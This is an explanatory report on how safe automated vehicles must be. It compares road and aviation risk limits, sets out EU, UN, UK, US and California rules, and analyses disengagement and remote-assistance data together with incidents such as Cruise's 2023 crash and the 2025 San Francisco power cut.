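
At 30 miles per hour, someone who drove for an hour every day would be involved in a death about once in 8,300 years.

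The road figure at that speed is 330 times aviation's 10⁻⁹, but the two aren't directly comparable. The road figure counts deaths from every cause, including drunkenness and ice, while the aviation figure is the limit for one failure condition. If an airliner with 150 people aboard had a single catastrophic condition, exactly at the limit, that killed everyone, it would average 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per flight hour, about half the road figure. With a hundred such conditions, the number the British assumed when they derived the limit, it would average 45 times the road figure. Real airliners average far fewer deaths per hour than that, and an airliner carries many more people than a car.

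### Which human driver?

"As safe as a human" could mean as safe as the average driver or as safe as a good one. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Roughly three in ten US road deaths involve a driver over the legal alcohol limit, so a vehicle that only matched the average would be much less safe than a sober, attentive driver.

The average also depends on where people drive. Suppose human drivers in a city cause 0.6 deaths per 100 million miles, because traffic there is slow, and a robotaxi that works only in that city causes 0.9. The robotaxi's death rate is below the national average, but replacing the city's drivers with robotaxis would raise deaths by half. A fair comparison needs crash data from the same kinds of road, at the same times and in the same weather, which are often missing.

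Crash data also leave out what drivers do well. NHTSA's website used to attribute 94% of serious crashes to driver error, and developers of automated vehicles used the figure to suggest that their products would prevent nearly all of them. NHTSA removed the figure in early 2022, partly under pressure from NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy. The Air Current connects this with research on airline pilots by Jon Holbrook, a cognitive scientist at NASA. Pilots deal with aircraft malfunctions on 20% of normal flights, and Holbrook extrapolated that they keep a flight safe more than 157,000 times for every serious accident to which pilot error contributes. The ratio may be very different for drivers, but an automated vehicle still has to reproduce their good decisions as well as avoid their bad ones.

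### The number in the EU's footnote

Among the main rules for automated vehicles, only the European Union's include a suggested limit on the rate of deaths. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of fully automated vehicles that work in a predefined area, drive a fixed route or park themselves. The manufacturer must show that its vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", meaning no more risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

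The manufacturer chooses the criteria for showing this. The suggested figure, given in a footnote, is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU, but manufacturers may use another metric if they can justify it. In its guidance, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, calls the figure an example and lists injuries, collisions and impact energy as alternatives. It also notes that the accident data behind the figure don't reflect how competent and careful drivers perform, although under the regulation manufacturers should take that into account where they can.

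The EU's suggested rate is about a third of the US road figure at 30 miles per hour. If every vehicle in the United States achieved it at that speed, about 11,100 people a year would die instead of 36,640. The EU rate is still 100 times aviation's limit for a single failure condition.

Under its small-series scheme, the EU also limits each type of automated vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year. If 1,500 vehicles each drove 4,000 hours a year at the suggested death rate, they would cause about 0.6 deaths a year. By the rule of three, they would need five years without a death to show that they had met that rate. The cap keeps the total harm small while there is little evidence of their safety. In *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), the European Commission moved to lift the cap first for automated valet parking, where vehicles may go no faster than 30 kilometres per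 hour, but did not change the footnote.

Two suggestions from the Joint Research Centre bear on the claim that vehicles in early deployment are held to looser limits. It suggests that tightening the acceptance criteria over time may be good practice, which implies a more lenient start. It also says that manufacturers may take into account how badly the public reacts to crashes by automated vehicles, which is a reason to start with strict criteria. Both suggestions are about harm, and neither covers how often a backup may take over.

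### When a crash is acceptable

The EU regulation is much more precise about particular manoeuvres. If another vehicle cuts in ahead, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision as long as it has enough time. The required time is consistent with a simple formula:

*T* = *v* / 2*β* + *ρ* + *τ* / 2.

Here *v* is how much faster the automated vehicle is travelling, *β* is how hard it can brake, *ρ* is the delay before it starts to brake, and *τ* is how long the brakes take to reach full force. For an ordinary vehicle, the regulation assumes braking at 6 metres per second squared, a delay of 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds to reach full force. At a speed difference of 60 kilometres per hour, the vehicle must avoid the collision if it has more than 1.64 seconds, and a crash doesn't count as a failure if it has less.

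For a bus with standing passengers, the formula assumes much gentler braking, and the threshold rises to 3.63 seconds. The regulation therefore doesn't require an automated bus to avoid some collisions with cars that an automated taxi would have to avoid, because braking harder could injure the standing passengers. When a pedestrian or cyclist is at risk, the regulation assumes hard braking even if passengers are standing.

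The regulation also allows for some collisions with pedestrians. A vehicle travelling at up to 60 kilometres per hour must avoid a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at normal walking speed. If something hides the pedestrian until the last moment, the vehicle only has to slow by at least 20 kilometres per hour before impact.

### A competent and careful driver

*UN Regulation No 157* (2021), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive on motorways while a person sits at the wheel without paying attention to the road. The regulation does not cap the number of vehicles, according to DG GROW's *EU 2022/1426 & interpretation document and transition to large series* (2024).

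Under Regulation 157, an automated system must avoid any crash that the benchmark driver could have avoided. In one version of the model, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise that another car is cutting in and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the force of gravity.

A test laboratory can check this in an afternoon, but nobody could check a death rate that quickly. However, the model driver only reacts, while a careful human may slow down earlier, on seeing a driver in the next lane glance over their shoulder. A system can match the model without doing the same. The model also sets a lower standard than a machine can meet, since the EU regulation assumes that an automated vehicle starts to brake after a tenth of a second.

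In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum extended the human benchmark to automated driving in general. It adopted two texts, UN Regulation 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) and a parallel Global Technical Regulation, GTR 26, because countries belong to two different agreements. Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale. GTR 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that the rules should take effect in January 2027.

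The draft that went to the vote required a system to be free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, explains that the draft relied on a safety case rather than a single pass mark. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The manufacturer also has to run a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and keep monitoring it after sale, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

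The "competent and careful driver" has no settled definition. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises guidance the UK proposed in May 2026, under which each manufacturer would explain how it had applied the idea. One company might simulate a reference driver, as Regulation 157 does, and another might list the behaviours expected of a good driver. The same vehicle could then pass or fail depending on which company's interpretation was used. The flexibility is practical because a model that works for a motorway cut-in is little help when a police officer waves traffic through a red light. But it means that approval authorities have to judge the manufacturer's definition as well as the vehicle.

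Learned driving systems make that judgement harder. Japan has asked the UN working group to consider separate requirements for vehicles in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to driving decisions. GlobalAutoRegs lists Japan's concerns, which include the difficulty of seeing why the model made a decision and of finding the cause of a crash.

### Britain and the United States

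The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles, but does not set an accident rate. The principles have two aims: authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads in Great Britain should be safer with these vehicles than without them. The second aim could fail even if the first succeeded. For example, if cheap robotaxis drew passengers away from trains, total road deaths could rise even though each robotaxi was safer than a human driver.

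The United States has no federal approval step for automated driving. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, most of which cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and airbags. A company can therefore put an automated driving system in an ordinary car without showing NHTSA that the system drives well, although states may have their own conditions.

The standards are harder to meet for a vehicle without a steering wheel, because many of them assume a driver is sitting behind one. NHTSA reviewed 81 standards to see how they could apply to new designs. A manufacturer whose design doesn't comply can request a temporary exemption, which has long been limited to 2,500 vehicles a year. Like the EU's cap, this limits how many people are exposed to the vehicles rather than how dangerous each vehicle may be.

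Most federal oversight comes after vehicles are on the road. Companies have to report certain crashes, and NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall if it finds an unreasonable risk to safety. In 2026 NHTSA asked to continue the crash reporting for another three years, with lighter requirements. With this approach, NHTSA doesn't have to guess how a new technology will fail, but people may be hurt before it learns of a fault.

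The draft UN text could change this, but probably not soon. NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft and on how it might relate to future US rules. The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and is accepting comments on that until July 2027.

### Stopping when the vehicle can't continue

An automated vehicle's usual last resort is to stop. The EU regulation requires the vehicle to bring itself to a minimal risk condition when it reaches the limits of the conditions it was built for, such as in heavy rain, or when a failure keeps it from driving. Passengers can also request a stop.

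The vehicle should aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, except after a severe failure, and stop in the safest possible place. From 50 kilometres per hour, a stop at that rate takes 3.5 seconds and 24 metres. The vehicle may leave only after its own checks or a human operator have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. A remote operator may help with this but may not drive, so they can't serve as the backup controller under the EU scheme. The backup is usually the automated system itself, using whatever still works, or a separate system if the manufacturer has included one.

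Each vehicle must record when and where it begins one of these manoeuvres and when and where it reaches the stopped state. Authorities could use these records to calculate how often the backup engages, but the regulation sets no limit on that frequency. They would also have to decide when an engagement ends. If a vehicle makes one 3.5-second stop in ten hours of operation, its backup has been in command for 0.01% of the time. If the vehicle then waits 20 minutes for someone to clear it, and the wait counts, the share rises to 3.3%.

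In its 2026 amendment, the Commission tried to prevent needless stops caused by small position errors in automated valet parking. If such an error makes a vehicle briefly seem to have left the car park, the vehicle can carry on without entering a minimal risk condition once it has confirmed where it is.

Under Regulation 157, the system first prompts the person in the driving seat to take over. If they don't respond, it begins to stop no sooner than ten seconds after the prompt. The British Act similarly requires vehicles that hand control to a person to be able to cope safely if that person does nothing. In the United States, NHTSA's voluntary guidance has included a fallback to a minimal risk condition since 2017, but no federal standard requires it.

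The new UN rules refer to a "mitigated" risk condition, which is a more accurate name because a stop can be dangerous. This part of the rules isn't finished. GlobalAutoRegs lists a British paper with open questions about how to define the condition and what must happen after the stop. It also lists proposals from Canada and several European countries that would have the system reduce its control gradually as a person takes over, and take control back if the person isn't driving safely.

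A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 showed how a fallback can make things worse. A human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath. Pulling out of traffic is usually sensible after a minor collision, but the car had misclassified this one. In the accident formula, this was a failure on demand, and a count of successful stops would not have predicted it. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles.

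Stopping can also harm the people inside, such as a passenger who is having a heart attack and needs the vehicle to keep going. HORIBA MIRA (2023), an engineering consultancy, developed a risk framework for automated vehicles that includes medical emergencies and assaults on board, as well as injuries from hard braking.

### The engineering standards underneath

Regulators leave much of the detail to engineering standards. ISO 26262, the one closest to aviation's approach, covers faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could happen, and whether the driver could prevent it. These ratings determine the hazard's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, and the higher levels have targets for random hardware failures.

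| Level | Highest rate of dangerous hardware failure per hour | Share of faults that must not cause harm by themselves |
|---|---|---|
| B (recommended) | 10⁻⁷ | 90% |
| C | 10⁻⁷ | 97% |
| D | 10⁻⁸ | 99% |

The targets apply to each safety goal, such as "the brakes must not fail without warning". Even at level D, the limit is ten times higher than aviation's limit for a catastrophic condition. Level D also allows a small share of single faults to be dangerous, while aviation allows none. If every vehicle in the United States had one safety goal that failed at exactly the level D limit, and vehicles averaged 30 miles per hour, there would be about 1,100 failures a year. Many would harm nobody, because a car can often stop.

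If an automated vehicle has nobody ready to take the wheel, engineers rating whether a driver could prevent harm can't assume that anyone will correct a fault. Many hazards therefore move to a higher level. Boeing's safety analysis for the 737 MAX similarly relied on pilots to correct a fault, and that assumption proved wrong.

A vehicle can also hurt someone when every part is working, for example if its software mistakes a white lorry in the camera image for the sky. ISO 21448 covers such cases, and the Joint Research Centre divides them into two types. In the first, the engineers specified the wrong behaviour or didn't think of the situation. In the second, they specified the right behaviour, but the equipment couldn't achieve it, for instance because the sensors work poorly in fog. Engineers following the standard are meant to look for unknown dangerous situations and reduce the risk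 from known ones, but the standard sets no permitted rate of harm.

Engineers can estimate the remaining risk by simulating many situations and weighting each by how often it occurs. If a child runs out from behind a parked van once in 1,000 hours, and the vehicle would kill the child in one of 100,000 such cases, this situation adds 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, a tenth of the EU's suggested total. The Joint Research Centre warns that simply adding up such risks can lead to wrong conclusions, because the cases that matter tend to be rare and strange.

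UL 4600, a standard for the safety of autonomous products, sets out what a safety case should contain. In a safety case, the manufacturer makes claims about the vehicle, explains why they follow from the evidence, and has an independent assessor check the reasoning. The standard doesn't set a required level of safety. A safety case can include evidence that no formula could combine, but the company that writes it wants to sell the vehicle, so its reliability depends heavily on how thoroughly the assessor looks for flaws.

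The argument must also remain valid after launch, so manufacturers track warning signs such as following too closely. GlobalAutoRegs describes a European Commission study of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large record of human driving. Given one crash and one uneventful stretch of driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead could be used to identify the crash about 88% of the time (a score of 0.883). This makes distance a useful warning sign for human drivers, but an automated vehicle may crash in ways that give no such warning.

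### How safe is safe enough?

The strongest argument for a low safety bar is that people also die in crashes that automated vehicles would have prevented if they had been allowed sooner. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, compared allowing automated vehicles onto US roads when they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early deployment saved more lives in nearly all of the scenarios, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more over several decades.

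A simplified example shows why. Suppose automated vehicles take over a tenth of US driving, where human drivers would have caused 3,664 deaths a year. Vehicles that are 10% safer than human drivers would save about 366 lives a year. If the vehicles become 90% safer after ten years under either policy, allowing them from the start instead of waiting those ten years saves about 3,660 lives. The argument for allowing them early is stronger if driving on real roads makes them improve faster.

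The case for starting early is weaker if early crashes turn the public against the technology. In the same example, going from 10% to 90% safer saves another 2,930 lives a year, so a backlash that delayed that improvement by 15 months would cancel the whole benefit of starting early. After the San Francisco crash, Cruise stopped its driverless service, partly because it hadn't been open with regulators about the dragging, and General Motors later stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. But the crash didn't stop the technology, and other companies' fleets kept growing.

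A bar of "slightly better than average" is also hard to check. A vehicle believed to be 10% safer could easily be 10% more dangerous, because a small fleet doesn't provide enough data to measure a death rate that precisely. Requiring a vehicle to look several times safer leaves room for error. On this view, a high bar reflects distrust of the early estimates more than an expectation that machines be perfect.

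Automated vehicles could reduce total deaths while killing more of some groups of road users. Suppose human driving in a city kills 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians and cyclists, and automated vehicles would kill 40 occupants and 40 pedestrians and cyclists. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 80, so the automated vehicles would be safer than the average driver. But they would kill twice as many pedestrians and cyclists, who never agreed to the change and get none of the convenience.

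A rule that no group may be worse off would keep these vehicles off the road, so it could block a technology that saves 20 lives. It also requires much more evidence. If pedestrians and cyclists account for a fifth of deaths, showing that they are no worse off takes about five times as much driving as showing the same for everyone together. Smaller groups, such as children or wheelchair users, would require even more driving. Regulators would probably have to limit the rule to a few large groups or test it using injuries and close calls instead of deaths.

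Under the European Commission's regulation, a vehicle must not put the lives of people inside it ahead of those outside, and if it can't avoid endangering someone, it must not choose between people by their personal characteristics. These rules cover only what the vehicle does in an emergency, so a manufacturer could follow both and still sell a vehicle that was worse than human drivers at noticing cyclists.

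## How often automated vehicles need help, and what regulators tolerate

California doesn't limit how often a safety driver may take over from an automated vehicle during testing. It does control what the company may do with the vehicle, such as whether it can run with nobody at the wheel, whether passengers can pay for rides, and where and in what weather it can drive. The claim that vehicles in early deployment may use their backups more than aircraft do is about half right, because regulators accept that early vehicles get a lot of help but haven't replaced 0.1% with a higher percentage.

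Two public figures for how often Cruise's cars needed help differ by a factor of about 6,000 because they count different kinds of help. Cruise averaged one reportable disengagement every 28,520 miles in 2020, according to The Robot Report. In 2023, the company said its cars typically had a remote assistance session every four to five miles, Gizmodo reported.

### Four kinds of help

| Kind of help | Who is in command | Is it an engagement? |
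|---|---|---|
| A safety driver takes the wheel | The driver | Yes |
| The vehicle stops itself because it can't continue | The automated system, or a separate backup if it has one | Yes |
| A remote assistant gives advice | The automated system | No |
| Staff go to the vehicle and move it | A person at the scene | No, it usually follows one |

One blocked street can produce several of these events. A driverless car might stop at a fallen tree, request a route around it from a remote assistant, be unable to fit through the suggested path, and wait for someone to collect it. A company could count this as one event or three. California's disengagement reports would not include the incident at all if the car was operating in a paid service.

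### How often safety drivers take over

Since 2014, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for automated vehicles, has required companies to report disengagements during testing. According to Claims Journal (2020), these reports were the only standardised public measure of the technology in the United States at the time, so people used them to rank companies despite the companies' objections.

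Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has one of the longest records. Its miles per disengagement rose from 5,600 to 11,000 in the 2018 reports, according to Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019). The figure reached about 30,000 in 2020, then fell to about 7,900 in 2021, when Waymo reported 292 disengagements, up from 21. Waymo attributed the increase in disengagements to a new vehicle, according to a Verge article copied on techyes.

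The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog took the latest figures for three companies from the reports for December 2024 to November 2025. The table's final column shows how long each takeover would have to last for the safety driver to be in control 0.1% of the time, assuming an average speed of 25 miles per hour.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Length of takeover that would give 0.1% |
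|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | 46 minutes |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | 93 seconds |

A driver who takes over to get round a badly parked lorry probably hands control back within about a minute. If so, all three fleets were below 0.1%, including Nuro's, which had about 94 times as many disengagements per mile as Zoox's. By this measure, test vehicles don't seem to need a looser limit than the one in the claim.

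But a disengagement involves only the last backup, the human safety driver. Many cars also have software that overrides the learned driving system. In the San Francisco test by Vitelli and colleagues, for example, hand-written rules were in control for 7.9% of the driving time. The state's figures don't include these interventions unless the safety driver also takes over.

### Why the numbers can't rank companies

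California's old rule required companies to report takeovers when the technology failed or when safe operation required one, and companies had to decide when safety required it. Suppose two companies use identical software, but one tells its drivers to take over whenever a cyclist comes within two metres, while the other tells them to wait until a collision looks likely. The first company will report far more takeovers, even though its testing may well be safer.

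Takeover rates also depend on the route. A company that tests on wide suburban roads will see fewer takeovers than one that tests in central San Francisco or deliberately sends its cars to the hardest junctions. Waymo's jump in 2021 may also reflect deliberately demanding testing, since it was using a new vehicle with new sensors, which a company should test with a driver aboard.

The counts can also be small. Zoox's figure is based on only 20 disengagements, so allowing for chance, its true average could be anywhere from about 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement. That range doesn't overlap with Waymo's, but differences in the companies' instructions to their drivers could easily explain the gap.

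The California DMV warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that the reports are not designed for comparing companies. They also leave out simulations, private roads, driving in other states, and everything a company does under a deployment permit, so they miss most of the driving that matters to the public. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's vehicles were covering over four million miles a week by February 2026. That is more than the test driving it reported in California in all of the previous year.

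### California's new reports

California approved new rules on 28 April 2026 that drop the disengagement reports. In California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department explains that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. Companies will instead report:

- *System failures*, when a test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the automated system from driving reliably.
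- *Immobilizations*, when a driverless vehicle gets stuck and a person has to move it.
- *Hard braking*, when a vehicle on a road with a limit of at least 35 miles per hour brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second.
- Miles driven, crashes, and notices from police about traffic violations.

The January 2026 draft of California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026) schedules the reports on failures, immobilizations, braking and mileage to begin 120 days after the rules take effect. If the rules took effect on the day they were approved, the 120 days ended on 26 August 2026, so there can't yet be much data.

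The immobilization reports should be the most useful for measuring backup use. Companies must report how many minutes the vehicle was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether other vehicles in the fleet got stuck within 50 metres of it. Dividing the stopped time by the fleet's driving time would give approximately the share of time its vehicles were immobilized. For example, a fleet that drove 100,000 miles at 15 miles per hour and had ten immobilizations of 20 minutes each would have been stuck for 0.05% of the time.

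The system failure reports have a more serious gap. A company clearly has to report a takeover caused by a broken camera. But if the software misreads the scene while every component works, the company might argue that nothing malfunctioned and might not report the takeover. The old count would have included it if the driver had to act for safety. The new rules remove a lot of noise, but they may also remove some of the best evidence of bad judgement by the primary controller.

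The department considered a much broader disengagement report. The deleted wording would have covered occasions when a remote driver or assistant stepped in to drive the vehicle or bring it to a minimal risk condition. Industry commenters preferred the narrower report on system failures, partly because they thought reporting routine events would be a burden. None of the new reports shows how often vehicles request remote advice.

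### Cruise's 2 to 4%

The published figure that comes closest to showing how much of the time driverless cars get help came from Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive. He wrote in a Hacker News comment that Cruise's vehicles had remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time on average in complex urban environments, which is 20 to 40 times the 0.1% in the claim.

The two percentages measure different things. In the claim, the backup flies the aircraft. Cruise's assistants only gave the car directions, so the share of time a backup was in control was zero. The car had often opened these sessions proactively.

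If a Cruise car averaged 12 miles per hour in city traffic and had a remote assistance session every 4.5 miles, its sessions were 22.5 minutes apart. If help took up 2 to 4% of the time, each session lasted about 27 to 54 seconds. Cruise had one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless vehicles, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*, so an assistant would have been busy between 30% and 80% of the time. At the upper end, cars would often have had to wait when several needed help at once.

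Vogt accepted this level because he thought it was already so low that reducing it much further wouldn't save much money, and because he found it useful to have people review some situations. A company that reasons this way will tolerate more help where labour is cheap, though the price of labour has no obvious connection with how dangerous the help, or the lack of it, might be.

### What Waymo and Tesla disclosed

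In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how often their vehicles use remote assistance. All seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) says only that the frequency "varies" for Aurora's driverless trucks. May Mobility, which runs shuttles, objected that companies measure the frequency differently and that the numbers could mislead people.

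Waymo says it has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* presents this as a sign that the vehicles handle the vast majority of situations by themselves.

That is probably true, but the staffing doesn't show that Waymo's vehicles need less help than Cruise's did. If the fleet drives four million miles a week at an average of 15 miles per hour, it drives for about 267,000 hours. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week. If each helped one vehicle at a time without pause, they could help for at most 4.4% of the driving time, slightly more than the top of Cruise's range. If vehicles needed help only 0.1% of the time, fewer than two assistants would be busy on average. Waymo presumably keeps some assistants in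 reserve, and some deal with crashes or check whether a car is clean, so the actual figure could be almost anywhere below 4.4%.

In its letter to Markey, Waymo argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its vehicles drive. The vehicle resolves the vast majority of its requests before an assistant answers, and requests per mile have fallen over time. This is a fair objection to counting requests, but Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan. The objection doesn't apply to that figure, which Waymo withheld as a trade secret.

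Tesla's remote staff have more power and can take direct control of a car that has stopped or is moving at no more than 2 miles per hour, then drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, according to Tesla's letter. Tesla calls this a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position. It is a full engagement, because a human has taken command. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour, but Waymo said in February 2026 that nobody had used it outside training.

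When Tesla began its Austin robotaxi service in June 2025, it also had an employee in the front passenger seat as a safety monitor. Its letter covers only the remote staff. A count of remote interventions would understate how much human help those early rides had, because the monitor could deal with a problem before the remote staff heard about it.

### When the advice is wrong

The companies say remote assistance can't make their vehicles dangerous, because the software stays in control and can reject a bad suggestion. If nobody answers, an Aurora truck is meant to carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

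The second part of this argument is stronger than the first. A vehicle can reject a path that would take it into a cyclist it has already detected. But it often requests help because it can't interpret the scene, which leaves it little basis for rejecting the answer. Markey's office describes an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Bad advice adds to the accidents that happen while the primary controller is in command, without increasing *f* or *q* in the accident formula.

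Markey's office emphasizes network delay. Waymo's signals take about 150 milliseconds to reach its assistants in the United States and 250 to reach those in the Philippines. At 25 miles per hour, a car travels about 1.1 metres in the extra tenth of a second. It could travel much farther in the seconds the assistant then needs to look at the scene and reply. The network delay would matter a great deal if the assistant were steering, but when the assistant only gives advice, it matters more whether the car can wait safely and whether the assistant understands what the cameras show.

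China has come closer to setting a number for remote help. According to Human Progress, its regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, though they have since relaxed this. The rule set a minimum number of operators regardless of how good a company's software was, and did not limit how much help the vehicles could receive.

### Permits instead of percentages

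California issues permits for automated vehicles in stages. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it may apply for the deployment permit it needs to offer a commercial service. The public may ride in a test vehicle only if the ride is free. In January 2025, California DMV (2025) listed six companies approved for driverless testing and three approved for deployment.

Under the new rules, a company must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase for cars and other light vehicles, or 500,000 miles for heavy vehicles, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It must also present a safety case.

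The 50,000-mile requirement is much too small to test for rare accidents. By the rule of three, driving that far without a crash would show only that the crash rate was below one per 17,000 miles, while human drivers in the United States average about 91 million miles per death. The requirement also does not screen companies by how often their drivers take over, because the published requirements set no maximum. At the 2025 rates, a company would expect about one disengagement in 50,000 miles if it matched Zoox, three if it matched Waymo and 77 if it matched Nuro. The mileage mainly ensures that a company has operated on public roads for a while, so the decision to let the safety driver leave depends on the safety case.

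In the first stage, a company may have any number of takeovers because a person in the driver's seat can act immediately. The second stage removes that backup, so the vehicle has to bring itself to a stop when something fails. A vehicle that needed a person to grab the wheel every 600 miles could be acceptable in the first stage but far too dangerous in the second.

The DMV can also restrict a permit without cancelling it. It can cut the number of vehicles, limit them to certain areas, speeds or hours, keep them off the road in bad weather, or require a test driver again. The draft text allows it to impose these restrictions immediately if it has evidence of an imminent hazard. To get a restriction lifted, the company has to submit data showing how it has fixed the problem.

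Some of the new rules set time limits for human help. Companies have to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. When local officials close off an emergency area, companies have to tell their vehicles to leave it within two minutes. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

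### Cruise loses a stage

A company that has reached driverless operation may have to return to safety drivers, as Cruise did after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month but still allowed it to test with safety drivers. Cruise withdrew its vehicles across the country, then started again with safety drivers in Dallas, Houston and Phoenix in 2024, according to Fortune (2024).

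One badly handled crash and a loss of trust led to the suspension, which did not depend on how often the cars needed remote assistance. Vogt gave the 2 to 4% figure only afterward. A limit on remote assistance probably wouldn't have helped, because the car decided by itself to pull over with the pedestrian underneath. A limit might even have discouraged Cruise from having a person look at the scene before the car moved.

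Federal regulators instead require a company that finds a safety defect in its software to recall it, which usually means installing a corrected version while the fleet stays in service. Waymo did this in 2024 after one of its cars hit a utility pole, and again in December 2025 because its cars had passed stopped school buses. A recall works well if the company has found the fault and fixed it correctly, but it protects passengers less if the new software has a fault of its own, because the company keeps the same number of cars on the same roads.

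### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Some Waymo cars stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing. Others stopped in the middle, and drivers had to swerve around them. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo temporarily suspended its service.

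Waymo's cars are programmed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. This normally delays the car by a few seconds. When an outage disabled many signals at once, requests came in together and some cars had to wait in traffic for an answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the scale of the outage and the number of disabled signals were the main causes of the gridlock.

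Waymo told Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) that its cars "successfully" handled 7,000 dark signals that day. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of times a car got stuck. If the cars had failed at 1% of signals, about 70 of them would have blocked a junction, enough to cause trouble in a city where human drivers were already confused. The power cut is a real example of the shared-backup problem, and it would barely affect a yearly average of remote assistance.

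Waymo had set up its confirmation process during early deployment and was now adapting it to a larger fleet, according to the Reuters article *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025). This is probably the best evidence that early vehicles can rely more on their backups. Asking a person to confirm every uncertain decision is cautious and takes little staff time with a few dozen cars, but it can block streets when hundreds operate in the same city. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they would cross junctions with unlit traffic signals more decisively, and by changing its emergency procedures, Autonomous Vehicle International reported.

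Crossing more decisively means requesting help less often, which removes a check. Little is lost if the assistants were mostly confirming what the car had already worked out, but if they were catching mistakes, the change will reduce delays and cause some crashes. Waymo logs every session, so it can tell which is the case, but outsiders don't have those records.

Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman, academics who study automated vehicle safety, told Reuters that robotaxi companies should face extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. Koopman pointed out that an earthquake would have been worse. Under their proposal, a company would have to show that it could cope when many cars fail at once. Testing a small fleet for 50,000 miles can't show that.

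### Whether less help means fewer crashes

Waymo reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars were in 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. A national average would have distorted the comparison.

The comparison comes from Waymo itself, and matching the area doesn't necessarily match the time of day or the weather. The human benchmark is also still an average that includes drunk drivers and old cars. But the difference is tenfold, so the benchmark would have to be ten times too high to eliminate Waymo's advantage.

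The evidence that Waymo's cars prevent deaths is much weaker than the evidence that they prevent serious injuries. At the national average of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about 1.4 deaths in 127 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had no deaths over that distance, the data would show only that their rate was below about 2.4 per 100 million miles, which is more than twice the human average.

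The available figures don't show that collisions rise and fall with requests for remote help. Waymo says its cars request help less often per mile than they used to. Yet its collisions in California rose from 6.2 to 7.1 per 100,000 trips in the last quarter of 2025, according to Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, an unofficial summary of filings with the state agency that oversees paid rides. There were about 260 collisions that quarter, many of them presumably minor, so the rise could be due to chance. Waymo hasn't published its request rate for the same months, so the relationship can't be tested properly.

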